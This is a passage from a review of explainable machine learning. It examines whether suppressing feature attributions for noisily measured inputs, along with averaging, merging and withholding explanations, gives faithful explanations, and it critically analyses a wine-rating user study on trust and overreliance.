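When errors are small, suppression helps little and is easy to overdo. At an error of 0.3 standard deviations, the best suppression improves the distance by only 8%, and a λ slightly more than twice the reference value cancels that improvement. At an error of 1 standard deviation, the reading is so poor that discarding it entirely does no worse than trusting it fully.

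The wine display looks doubtful by this standard. Alcohol kept about 52% of its score and vinegar taint about 42%. Both had an error of half a standard deviation in the user studies, and the table gives a minimum of 60% for an error of that size. The minimum would be lower if there were good substitutes among the exact inputs. If an exact input has a correlation of 0.5 with the uncertain one, the minimum falls to 50%, which alcohol would just meet and vinegar taint would still miss. The original explanation may therefore have described the model more closely, even by the measure that Wang and colleagues designed for suppression, though the simplified model isn't enough to establish this for a real network.

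Suppression helped more on wines where the Baseline was poor, and part of this is a real benefit. LIME fits different weights for different wines, and where it puts a heavy weight on a noisy input, the variance term is large and suppression has more to remove. But some of the pattern would appear even if suppression were useless. If two explainers are equally good on average and go wrong on different wines, the second will usually beat the first on the wines where the first did worst. One could separate the two effects by sorting the wines by their variance term alone, which a designer can calculate in advance from the weights and the known errors.

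Suppression also risks discounting a weight twice. If a predictor learned from readings as noisy as those it will see in use, training has already flattened its response to them. McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026), in *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data*, call the fraction of the true slope that remains the reliability ratio, which is 80% when the error is half a standard deviation. A suppressed explanation of that predictor would cut a weight that is already right for noisy readings by roughly another fifth, leaving about 64% of the true slope.

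### A perfect score for the wrong reasons

A more basic problem is that Expected Faithfulness Distance checks only the total. Suppose the predictor puts a wine 2.3 points above average. One explanation gives all 2.3 points to sulphites alone, and another gives them all to pH alone. The winery measured both inputs without error, so noise affects neither explanation, and both totals match the prediction. Both explanations therefore get a perfect score, a distance of exactly zero, even though they credit entirely different inputs and neither gives any points to alcohol, the input the predictor relies on most.

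An explanation that copied a linear predictor's weights exactly would have a distance of 3.3 because of the alcohol error alone. An arbitrary explanation can therefore rank above a completely accurate one on this measure.

LIME could not easily produce an explanation as bad as the pH one, because it has to fit thousands of copies at once. Averaging the distance over many wines would also reveal the problem, since pH would not consistently match the predictor across wines. This makes the measure harder to fool, but it still doesn't check the individual scores. In Burger's census experiment, shuffling the records reduced the average gap between LIME's output and the predictor's for the person being explained from about 0.043 to 0.034. Someone who checked only that person's output would have picked the explainer that used shuffled records, which don't preserve how the features go together. Burger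 thinks neither set of weights is automatically wrong, because linear models fitted to different samples can describe different aspects of a non-linear predictor.

A better test changes an input and checks whether the scores predict the change in the predictor's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, describes a standard measure of this kind, infidelity, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual changes. If a tester raises alcohol by one percentage point, the predictor's rating goes up by 3. The Baseline weight predicts a rise of 3, the suppressed weight predicts about 1.6, and the explanation that credits only pH predicts no change. Their squared errors are 0, about 2 and 9, so infidelity distinguishes explanations that the total cannot.

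*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the same idea in its definition of faithfulness, which requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of changing the input. It also requires the model to have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Otherwise, the test may compare the explanation with a meaningless output. For example, a wine with much more alcohol and everything else unchanged may be unlike any wine in the predictor's training data.

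The result also depends on which changes the tester makes. Here is the two-input example from above, with a correlation of 0.5.

| Change | Predictor's rating | Suppressed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Raise sulphites by 1 standard deviation, alcohol fixed | +0.3 | +0.87 |
| Raise alcohol by 1 standard deviation, sulphites fixed | +2.0 | +0.86 |
| Compare with wines that have 1 standard deviation more sulphites, and on average 0.5 more alcohol | +1.3 | +1.3 |

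The suppressed explanation is badly wrong about what happens when one input changes alone. It is exactly right about the average difference between real wines with more and less sulphites, because those wines also differ in alcohol. It therefore describes the wines accurately, but not how the predictor uses sulphites.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes the same choice for Shapley values, another family of attributions. One version breaks the links between inputs and shows what the model uses. The other keeps the links, so an input can receive credit for the information it carries about other inputs. The paper argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. Someone debugging the predictor, or deciding whether to buy a better alcohol meter, needs scores that are true to the model, and suppression makes them less so.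 Suppressed scores are more useful to someone studying what distinguishes good wines, though it would then help to label the chart accordingly.

Even this assumes that the predictor is worth imitating. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model reproduced 92% of the variance in those outputs but explained only 67% of the variance in actual costs, compared with 78% for a linear model trained directly on the costs. So an explainer can imitate a network closely and still miss most of what makes the network useful.

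Eshbaugh also trained a network on house prices in middle-income areas and tested it on the richest ones. The linear imitation predicted prices there better than the network did, although it matched the network no more closely than before. The total of a suppressed explanation might similarly be closer to a wine's actual quality than the model's prediction is. Expected Faithfulness Distance does not measure this because it does not use the wine's actual quality.

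### Retraining the predictor instead

A designer can remove the mismatch between a suppressed explanation and the predictor by changing the predictor. Wang and colleagues also tried this, training the network with an extra penalty on its attributions to uncertain inputs so that it learned to rate wines while relying less on those inputs. An ordinary explanation of the retrained network gives them small scores because the network uses them less.

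They used Integrated Gradients for this penalty. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, so a penalty on attributions is useful only if one can calculate how each attribution responds to each weight. This is straightforward for Integrated Gradients because its scores are calculated from the network's slopes. LIME would need new copies and a new regression for every wine at every step. Integrated Gradients scores also always have the right total, so the network cannot lower the penalty by making that total inaccurate. It has to shift its reliance to other inputs or change its predictions.

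*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) traces the idea of penalising attributions during training to work from 2017, which used it to train models that relied on different features but had similar test accuracy. This is encouraging for suppression because it suggests that a network can sometimes stop using an input with little loss of accuracy. However, the same review mentions a 2019 method that pushed a model's attributions towards given scores without improving test accuracy, and *Where Not to Learn* (2026) notes that predictive performance can be sensitive to such penalties. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) adds that the penalty is only as good as the attribution method. If the scores don't reflect what drives the prediction, training will improve the scores without changing how the model makes its predictions.

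In the wine simulation, the retrained predictor's accuracy first rose and then fell as λ increased, as expected from the table of noise levels above. Relying slightly less on a noisy reading removes more noise than information, but beyond some point the network discards information it needs. A mild penalty can also improve accuracy by keeping a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data, an effect unrelated to measurement error.

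The explanations may also benefit. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows that in a simple one-layer network, the stability of Integrated Gradients depends on the size of the weights and on how sharply the output curves. It recommends working on how the predictor is trained rather than designing new explainers. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) instead changes the explainer, by reweighting the slopes along the path from the reference input to the actual one. This method aims to reduce noise in the slopes while preserving the model's genuine sensitivity to each input. Suppression, by contrast, deliberately understates that sensitivity when an input is badly measured.

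#### What changes for the user

The main argument against retraining is that it changes the ratings. The new network's boundary between good and bad wines is in a slightly different place, which can change the advice for a wine near 50 points from accept to reject. A company that has tested and approved its predictor may not want to replace it just to make the explanations tidier. Retraining also makes experiments harder to interpret, because users who see new bars and a new rating may be reacting to either.

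The two methods can give different scores, but a linear example shows when they agree. If the retraining penalty weights each squared attribution by the input's error variance, the retrained weights follow the matrix formula given earlier for suppressed LIME, except that the correlations are those among the wines in the training data. If LIME's copies keep these correlations, both methods move the same amount of weight to the same inputs. If LIME draws each input separately, as it does by default, the suppressed explanation only shrinks the uncertain scores, while the retrained predictor still learns to use the exact inputs as substitutes. The methods can also differ in real networks because retraining can change how inputs interact, whereas a linear explainer can only reweight them. So even when the bars look alike, retraining has changed the network itself, while suppression has changed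 only the description of the original network.

#### Predictors that know how good each reading is

A predictor retrained with a fixed penalty applies the same penalty to every alcohol reading, however accurate the reading is. If one winery has a laboratory and another uses a less accurate meter, the predictor underuses the laboratory's readings. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, studied this problem in medicine, where hospitals follow different protocols or buy tests from different manufacturers. A prediction model can perform worse on new patients just because someone measured its inputs differently. Suppressing the explanation is more flexible because the designer can supply a different measurement error for each wine.

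More recent predictors get the same flexibility by taking the quality of each value as part of their input. Leng, Tsekhmistrenko and colleagues (2026), in *NANO*, did this for neural networks that turn each cell of a table into a vector of numbers. NANO blends the vector for the supplied value with a learned vector that stands for "not observed". The value's share of the blend is

$$\alpha=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

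where τ² is the uncertainty about the value before anyone measured it and σ² is the variance of the measurement's error, both on the scale of the vectors. An exact reading gets a share of 1, a wild guess gets 0, and an error half as large as τ gives 0.8. This is the same fraction by which suppression shrinks a single uncorrelated input, except that the predictor now applies it before making its prediction.

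Leng and colleagues trained with mixed confidence levels on eleven datasets and nine network designs. They found that a single trained model could handle different levels, and that its predictions improved steadily as the supplied values became more reliable. The formula is optimal only under simplifying assumptions. The vector for "not observed" is learned and need not equal the average that the theory calls for, so the blend is well motivated but has no exact guarantee.

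McCoy and colleagues instead adapted a method that sums the outputs of many small decision trees. Their version treats the true value of each noisy input as unknown. It alternates between adjusting the trees and drawing plausible true values based on the reading, the outcome and the error variance. In simulations, it predicted better than the ordinary version and gave more robust uncertainty estimates. Like suppression, it needs someone to supply the error variance, which McCoy and colleagues suggest estimating from repeated measurements or a separate calibration dataset.

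This method moves the weights in the opposite direction to suppression. It tries to recover how the outcome depends on the true alcohol content, so it undoes the flattening that noisy readings cause. An explanation of the fitted trees could well give alcohol a larger score than before, while the doubt about the reading shows up as a wider range around the prediction. With NANO, an ordinary explainer should give a doubtful reading a small score, and that score would describe what the model did with the reading.

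Zhang and colleagues handle blurred photographs by training the explanation directly. They first train a network on sharp images and keep its heatmaps as a reference. A second network then learns from blurred copies, with a loss that combines errors in the label with the squared difference between its heatmap and the reference. It can also learn to estimate how blurred an image is when this isn't known in advance. Fine-tuning on blurred images without the heatmap term improved the labels but left the heatmaps distorted. Adding the term improved both, which avoided the trade-off between accuracy and explanation that a large λ creates. But the method needs a clean version of every training example, and blur is a systematic error that a network can learn to correct for. If an alcohol meter's errors are random, training cannot recover the true value from the reading alone.

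## Averaging, consensus and withholding as other ways to remove uncertainty

Besides penalizing uncertain inputs, researchers have made explanations look more decisive by averaging many into one, merging conflicting ones, and leaving out whatever the evidence does not settle. Most of this work deals with unstable explainers or competing models rather than bad measurements, but it similarly gives users a tidier display that omits some of the uncertainty.

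### Averaging over altered copies

The best-known averaging method comes from image recognition. To see which pixels led a network to its label, a programmer can calculate the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel and draw the slopes as a map. Such maps are usually speckled, with high scores on pixels that look randomly chosen. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the slopes fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their method adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

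$$\hat{M}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here *M* is the map for a single image, *n* is the number of copies and σ is the amount of noise. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Training the network on noisy images, a technique Bishop had analysed, also cleaned up the maps, and combining it with averaging worked best.

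The user gets one map and does not see how much the 50 maps differed. Wang and colleagues drew hypothetical readings in much the same way, but they used the spread, which averaging discards, to estimate attribution uncertainty.

Suppose a predictor adds 3 points of rating per percentage point of alcohol above 12%, and nothing below that. For a reading of 12.2%, the slope is 3. If the programmer makes copies of the reading and adds noise with the standard deviation of the alcohol meter's error, 0.61, about 63% of the copies lie above 12% and the average slope is 1.9. This average is a sensible expectation for someone who doubts the reading, but the predictor's slope is always either 0 or 3. Averaging would change nothing with a linear predictor, because every copy has the same slope, whereas suppression would still shrink an uncertain input's weight.

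According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the average slope is the exact slope of a different model, a blurred version of the predictor. This holds only if the slopes keep their signs. Averaging their sizes turns +2 and −2 into 2 instead of 0, and the result is not the slope of any smoothed model. But when the signs are kept, an input that matters strongly in both directions can disappear from the map.

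Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map is. They acknowledged that the speckles might be a faithful picture of a network that really does rely on scattered pixels. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They link speckled maps to sharp transitions in the network itself, and define an "explanation gap", which is the squared difference between the slopes of the original model *f* and the smoothed model, summed over the data:

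$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f)=\int\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\rVert^2\,dx$$

The smoothed model is rarely available, so they estimate the gap from how much the map's level of fine detail changes. SmoothGrad reduced this measure of detail by 27% for a plain convolutional network, by 6% for ResNet-50 (a larger standard network), and by less than 1% for a vision transformer. So averaging may alter an explanation a lot or hardly at all, and a user who sees only the finished map cannot tell which. The estimate would also miss any difference between two maps with equally fine detail in different places.

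Recent work tries to smooth the network instead of its explanation. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the plain network's activation function with a smoother one, the detail in its unaveraged map fell by about half, leaving little for SmoothGrad to remove. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combined a blurring step inside the network with adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network). In its user study, 65 graduate students with computer-vision experience rated on a five-point scale whether an explanation made them trust the model's classification. The average rating was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring as well.

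The students therefore trusted the new networks more, although these networks classified about 80% of images correctly on the study's two datasets, compared with about 90% for the ordinary networks. This is not necessarily over-trust, since the new networks were much harder to fool with altered images. But the study collected only ratings, so it could not detect overreliance.

### Merging several explanations into one

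Averaging requires scores in the same units, which different explainers do not provide. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 24 of 25 practitioners said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. LIME, for instance, gives the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, gives contributions that add up to the prediction. The practitioners instead recognised a disagreement when two explanations differed in their top features, or in the order or signs of those features.

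Many merging methods therefore discard the scores and keep only the rankings. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) take rankings from LIME, SHAP and Anchor. Anchor looks for rules that nearly guarantee a prediction. They grade each ranking on simplicity, faithfulness and stability, and turn the grades into a weight for each method. In the simplest version, each feature then gets points for its place in each ranking, with 1 point for first place, 1/4 for second and 1/9 for third. They aim only to keep the merged ranking from being the worst on any of the three grades.

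Such a steep scale gives first places a lot of influence. With five features and equal weights, a feature that one method ranks first and the other two rank last gets 1.08 points, while a feature that all three rank second gets only 0.75. The merged ranking can thus put a disputed feature above one that every method ranks highly, without showing the user that the methods disagreed. It also omits the signs and sizes of the scores, so a winemaker could learn that alcohol mattered most, but not whether it raised or lowered the rating.

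*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) also merges rankings, but penalises features whose scores differ in sign between methods. It avoids an ordinary mean because opposite scores can cancel to zero even when every method gives the feature real weight. The penalty prevents this, but a low rank may then mean either that the feature is weak or that the methods disagree about it.

The same idea applies across models. Sessa, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Rashomon Effect through ranking aggregation*, merge the rankings of the nearly equally accurate models in a Rashomon set. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) collects many near-optimal explanations and has language-model agents extract the majority interpretation, which changes less as more explanations are added. The paper argues that a claim that recurs across many explanations is far more likely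 to reflect a genuine relationship in the data than one that depends on a particular starting template. This is plausible if the explanations' errors are independent, but models trained on the same data can share a mistake. Many classifiers trained on the online posts described earlier could have learned to rely on the word "Posting", and a majority vote would then have confirmed it.

#### Training a model so that explainers agree

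Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the predictor instead. They trained networks on the usual loss plus a term that grows when two explainers, raw gradients and Integrated Gradients, disagree. The term combined the correlation of the explainers' scores with the correlation of their rankings. On California house-price data, the share of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, it rose from 56% to 79%. The networks lost some accuracy but still beat a linear model on all three datasets.

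Explainers might agree only because their scores have become meaningless. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random inputs with no predictive value. On electricity data, LIME ranked random inputs among the top five in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement, so this kind of error did not increase. Training for agreement also made the networks more nearly linear, but that alone does not explain the increased agreement, because another way of making them more linear barely improved it.

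Unlike a merged ranking, an explanation of the retrained network describes the model that makes the predictions. But agreement between explainers is less reassuring when a programmer has trained the network to produce it. It also gives no information about other models, since explainers could agree on a different explanation for a second network trained in the same way. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test whether people make better judgements with models trained for agreement.

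### Reporting only what all good models support

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that when equally good models give different reasons for the same prediction, a practitioner has no principled way to choose between them. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) measured how much similarly accurate models agreed on feature rankings in scene understanding. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.32 for one type of model and 0.07 for another. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* cautions that low agreement between attributions does not prove that the models work by different mechanisms.

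*Partial Order in Chaos* proposes to tell users only what every sufficiently accurate model supports. The designer first sets an error tolerance, and models within it count as good. If the good models disagree on the sign of a feature's attribution, the explanation omits that feature. It ranks one remaining feature above another only if all the good models agree. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered. In the final version, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) apply this method to feature importance across a whole dataset as well as to single predictions.

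An artificial example in the paper has four inputs. At the point being explained, the first two matter equally by construction, the third matters less and the fourth has no effect. Five networks with similar errors gave average scores of 3.90, 4.65, 2.23 and −0.15. The average therefore ranks the second input above the first, as did four of the five networks, though the exception was the second most accurate. In this example, the partial order leaves out exactly the results that would have misled the user. It places the first two inputs above the third without ranking them against each other, and omits the fourth because the sign of its score differs between networks.

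A partial order never contradicts the averaged ranking of the same models, because a relation that holds in all of them also holds on average. But it contains fewer relations, and raising the tolerance can only remove more. In a study of house prices between about $50,000 and $500,000, the paper allowed $200 of extra error. For the cheapest house, the bar chart of the best-fitting model showed that the lack of a garage clearly lowered the predicted price. Some models within the tolerance gave this feature the opposite sign, so the partial order left it out.

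The paper also examined COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the United States to estimate the risk that someone who has been arrested will reoffend. It gave a 22-year-old Black man a score of 6 and a 54-year-old white man a score of 3. The paper fitted its own models to COMPAS scores, and the best of them attributed part of the difference to race. When models with up to 2% more loss were included, some gave race the opposite sign, so race dropped out of the explanation, while age remained as the most important factor. The paper does not present this result as a fact about COMPAS, because its models used 7 features and COMPAS uses 137.

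A reader who saw only the final explanation might conclude that race made no difference, but the models do not show whether it did. An omitted feature may have no influence, or it may have a large influence in some good models and the opposite influence in others. The reader cannot tell these cases apart from the omission alone.

### Keeping the range visible

A designer can report how far a disputed score varies instead of withholding it. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) constructs "uncertainty sets" meant to contain the explanation of the best possible model, which nobody knows because every trained model reflects a limited sample.

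One of their methods starts with all the models whose loss on the sample is close to the lowest. If each model's sample loss differs from its true loss by at most ε, the best possible model can look worse than the model with the lowest sample loss by at most 2ε, because the first loss may be too high by ε and the second too low by ε. The method therefore keeps every model within 2ε of the lowest sample loss. To find the highest and lowest scores a feature can have within this set, it trains models for both accuracy and a higher or lower score, moving the score as far as the permitted loss allows.

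Marx and colleagues tested several methods on artificial data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They wanted at least 95% of the ranges to contain the true score.

| How the range was made | Ranges containing the true score | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Spread among retrained models | 51% | 0.25 |
| All models with nearly the lowest loss | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
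| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The Bayesian method draws models according to how plausible they are, given the data and some prior assumptions. The conformal method simulates datasets from models with known explanations and measures how far the estimated explanations are from the known ones. When the prior assumptions had the wrong mean, the Bayesian ranges contained the true score only 75% of the time, while the conformal ranges became somewhat wider than necessary.

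The first row shows the risk of retraining a model many times and treating the spread as the uncertainty, because here that spread missed the true score about half the time. The second method is safe, but its ranges are so wide that they may be of little use to the user. On a real wine dataset, even the narrower conformal ranges overlapped so much that it was hard to say which features mattered most. Weight, horsepower and engine displacement clearly stood out in data about cars' fuel consumption. These ranges describe the relationship in the data, not the behaviour of any one predictor.

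### One score from three models

Suppose a winery has three equally accurate models, which give alcohol scores of +2, +1 and −1 for the same wine. A user would learn the following about alcohol from each procedure.

| Procedure | What the user sees | New score? | Disagreement hidden? | Gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | +0.67 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Merge the rankings | A rank without a sign | No | Yes | No |
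| Report the majority's sign | Alcohol raised the rating | No | Yes | No |
| Require agreement on sign | Nothing | No | Yes, unless a note explains the omission | Yes |
| Show the range | −1 to +2 | No | No | No |

None of the three models gives alcohol a score of +0.67, but for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, this is exactly the score from a combined model that averages the three ratings. Combining models can also improve accuracy. In the artificial example with five networks, the combined network had a typical error of 0.42, compared with 0.47 or more for each network alone. If the winery rates its wines with the combined model, +0.67 is a faithful score, though it still hides the disagreement among the three models. If the winery uses only one model, the faithful score is that model's own.

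Requiring every model to agree becomes stricter as the number of models grows. If each good model independently had a 5% chance of giving alcohol a negative score, ten models would all give a positive score 60% of the time, but a hundred would do so less than 1% of the time. *Partial Order in Chaos* reduces this dependence on the number of models by considering, where possible, all the models within the tolerance instead of a sample. The result then depends on the tolerance. If the model with the score of −1 were slightly less accurate than the other two, a designer could exclude it by tightening the tolerance. The explanation would then show that alcohol raised the rating, and the average would rise from +0.67 to +1.5.

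Leaving out a score also affects how the user reads the rest of the chart. In the original wine display, the bars other than alcohol add up to −0.2, which suggests a slightly below-average wine even though the rating shown is above average. Suppression by penalty largely avoids this mismatch by shifting attribution to the other inputs. The chart then looks complete, but this also means the user sees no gap to ask about.

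## The wine-rating experiment on showing and suppressing uncertainty

To study how people react to such charts, Wang and colleagues asked participants to accept or reject wines with help from the rating system. Participants were supposed to accept wines above 50 points and reject the rest. The experiment had five conditions, including the Baseline, Show, Suppress and ShowSuppress displays. Each participant saw two conditions and judged 15 wines in each. The analysis covers 131 people and 3,930 decisions. If the conditions came up equally often, about 52 people saw each one.

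Two of the five wine properties had measurement errors, and the wines scored between 40 and 60. Borderline wines suit this kind of study because almost anyone would accept a wine rated 85, whatever the bars looked like. Near 50, people have more reason to look at the explanation and to worry about an uncertain measurement.

### Results against Baseline

Participants rated their trust in the system and their confidence in their own decisions on scales where 0 is neutral and 3 is the maximum. Both ratings were higher with Suppress than with Baseline, and participants also made more correct decisions with Suppress.

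| Measure | Baseline | Suppress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 1.35 | 1.92 | +0.57 |
| Confidence in own decisions | 1.22 | 1.74 | +0.52 |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 13.9 | +1.3 |

People already trusted the system under Baseline. The increase of 0.57 is equivalent to slightly more than half of them moving up one step on the scale and the rest not changing. The effect on decisions looks larger when expressed as mistakes, which fell from 2.4 to 1.1 per 15 wines.

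Trust rose to 1.87 with ShowSuppress, almost as high as with Suppress, even though ShowSuppress displays error ranges. So showing uncertainty does not necessarily cancel the gain in trust, at least when suppression has already made the ranges smaller.

Show had no measured benefit, and participants took 3.0 seconds longer per decision with it than with Baseline. The delay adds up to only 45 seconds over 15 wines, but it would matter to an inspector who judges hundreds a day.

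The evidence for better decisions is weaker than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues did not include the number of correct decisions in their pre-registration, the plan that researchers file before collecting data so that they cannot choose favourable measures afterwards. None of the displays differed significantly from Baseline on Decision Quality, another measure of performance.

They did find an effect of suppression on Decision Quality when they pooled the displays, comparing Suppress and ShowSuppress with Baseline and Show. Pooling doubles the number of observations on each side, which reduces the random error in the difference by about 30%, so it can reveal an effect that the separate comparisons miss. But the pooled comparison group includes Show, so if Show made decisions slightly worse, suppression would look better even if it were no better than Baseline. Some improvement in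 decisions seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

### People who dislike uncertainty

Wang and colleagues also looked at whether the effects depended on how well people tolerate uncertainty. Among less tolerant participants, average confidence rose by 1.22, from 0.64 with Baseline to 1.86 with Suppress. This was more than twice the gain across all participants. If the less tolerant made up about half of the sample, the more tolerant half would have gained little or nothing.

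This fits the psychological argument for suppression. If the finding holds up, the average result is a poor guide for designers. Suppression might help anxious first-time users a lot but do nothing for laboratory staff who handle measurement errors every day.

However, the analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers were looking for patterns rather than testing a prediction made in advance. The test of whether the effect on confidence depended on tolerance gave a p-value of .0032, which is well below the common threshold of .05 but only marginal under the stricter threshold the study used. A strict threshold is sensible in a study with many measures and displays, because even if there were no real effects, 20 independent tests at .05 would produce at least one "significant" result 64% of the time.

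Users can also become more confident without judging any better. Added confidence helps a nervous user if the advice is right, but if it is wrong, the nervousness may have been a useful warning.

### The system was always right

Every prediction in the experiment was on the correct side of 50. A participant who ignored the bars and followed the system's original rating would have got all 15 wines right, so participants made mistakes only when they departed from that rating.

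The number of correct decisions therefore measures reliance. Participants agreed with the original rating 84% of the time with Baseline and about 93% of the time with Suppress. They may have relied on the rating more with Suppress because they understood the wines better or because the tidier chart gave them fewer reasons to object, and either would produce the same number of correct decisions.

A person and the system together also could not do better than the system alone. Such an improvement, called complementary performance, is a common reason for keeping a person involved. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that, in earlier controlled studies, explanations could increase reliance without improving complementary performance. The wine results are compatible with that pattern, since a display that persuaded people to accept every rating without thinking would have received a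 perfect score.

Wang and colleagues controlled the system's correctness so that its errors would not affect the comparison between displays. People lose trust in a system when they see it make mistakes, so if one group had happened to see more wrong ratings than another, the difference in trust might have come from those errors rather than from the bars. Wang and colleagues also expected that suppression could lead to inappropriate trust when predictions are wrong, so they did not present the result as evidence that suppression is safe in general.

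An experimenter could hold correctness constant without making it perfect, for example by including exactly three wrong ratings among the 15 wines in every condition. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) used a more realistic mix of right and wrong predictions. Its participants each made 40 choices about people described in three datasets, with help from an AI that was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset. After each choice, they learned whether they had been correct, which gave them a chance to notice when the AI was unreliable.

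Perfect accuracy is especially unrealistic for borderline wines. The alcohol error alone gives a wine that deserves 52.3 about a 10% chance of a rating below 50, and a wine that deserves 51 about a 29% chance. The experiment used borderline wines, for which noisy readings cause the most wrong predictions, but left out those wrong predictions.

#### How far the benefit might carry over

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose people follow the system equally often whether it is right or wrong, at the rates observed in the experiment. If *q* is the share of predictions that are right, switching from Baseline to Suppress changes the number of correct decisions per 15 wines by

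$$1.29\,(2q-1)$$

because relying on the system more gains correct decisions when it is right and loses them when it is wrong.

The assumption may favor suppression too much, since hiding uncertainty could make people follow wrong predictions much more often. Suppress raised agreement with correct predictions by 8.6 percentage points, so agreement with wrong predictions would have to rise by 8.6*q*/(1 − *q*) points to cancel the benefit. These calculations are extrapolations from the experiment's results.

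| Predictions that are right | Change in correct decisions per 15 wines | Increase in following wrong predictions that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +1.3 | Does not apply |
| 90% | +1.0 | 77 percentage points |
| 80% | +0.8 | 34 percentage points |
| 70% | +0.5 | 20 percentage points |
| 60% | +0.3 | 13 percentage points |
| 50% | 0 | 9 percentage points |

If the system is right 90% of the time, suppression would almost certainly still increase the number of correct decisions. At 60% or 70%, a moderate rise in overreliance would cancel the benefit. Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppression would become harmful sooner for a winery that loses far more by selling a bad wine than by discarding a good one.

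An experiment of about the same size could probably have given a clear result for the middle rows. Showing three wrong ratings to each of the 52 people in a condition would produce about 156 responses to wrong ratings for every display. That should be enough to detect an increase of 34 percentage points, even though responses from the same person resemble each other.

#### The effect on Show and on suppression itself

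The lack of wrong predictions put Show at a particular disadvantage. In practice, an error range is useful mainly because it may help users notice that a rating could be wrong. When every rating is right, any doubt the range causes can only lead to mistakes or delays. Users may have spent the extra 3.0 seconds on checks that would have been useful with a less reliable system.

Show might not have won a fairer test. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw uncertainty scores for a model that classifies blood cells and still agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong.

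The design may also have hidden an advantage of suppression. If an alcohol reading is far too high, the original rating may end up on the wrong side of 50 while the suppressed rating, which relies less on alcohol, stays on the right side. A user who followed the suppressed rating would then make a better decision. In the experiment, the original ratings were always on the right side, so a suppressed rating could at best lead to the same decision.

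### Several changes at once

Even if the gains in trust and confidence are real, their cause is unclear. Suppression changed the total rating as well as the bars, and participants were instructed to use the suppressed version of the explanation.

People compare the total with 50, so a rise like the one from 52.3 to 52.6 in the wine display makes the decision look easier, even to someone who ignores the bars. For other wines, suppression would move the total towards 50 and make the decision look harder, so the overall effect depends on which wines the experimenter chooses.

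Suppression also narrows the range around the total, which could affect comparisons between Show and ShowSuppress. If we count only the error in the alcohol reading, the original rating of 52.3 has a range from 49.3 to 55.3. This includes the threshold of 50, so a careful user can see that the wine might deserve to be rejected. After suppression, the range is about 51.0 to 54.2, and the wine looks safely acceptable. People may trust the second display more just because its range no longer crosses the threshold.

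An experiment could isolate the effect of the bars by using only wines whose total does not change. In the earlier two-input example, the total stays the same when the alcohol reading is exactly what one would guess from the sulphites. The bars for such a wine still change, with sulphites gaining as many points as alcohol loses. If trust still rose, a change in the rating could not be the reason.

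The instruction to use the suppressed version is a separate problem. It suggests that experts consider this version better, and some participants may have reported more trust for that reason. Others may have been doing as they were told. The instruction makes sense for testing the method as a company might introduce it, with a notice that explains the adjustment, but it makes the experiment less useful for finding out whether the scores themselves are more convincing.

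An experimenter could measure the effect of the recommendation with a placebo group. This group would see the original bars with a false notice that the system had adjusted them for uncertain readings, and the researchers would tell them the truth afterwards. If trust rose as much as it did with Suppress, the notice alone could provide most of the benefit, which would be a good reason to doubt that the benefit is worth having.

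The result for Show is similarly limited because it comes from one way of drawing uncertainty. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found that seemingly minor choices in how to draw an explanation affected how people perceived it. It suggests that part of the effect may come from the "within-the-bar bias", the tendency to consider values inside a bar more likely than values equally far beyond its end. If this applies to the wine chart, a user who sees a score of +2.5 with an equal margin on both sides may think the true score is probably lower. A chart that marks the score with a dot instead of a bar might give a different result.

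### Trust and confidence as measures of success

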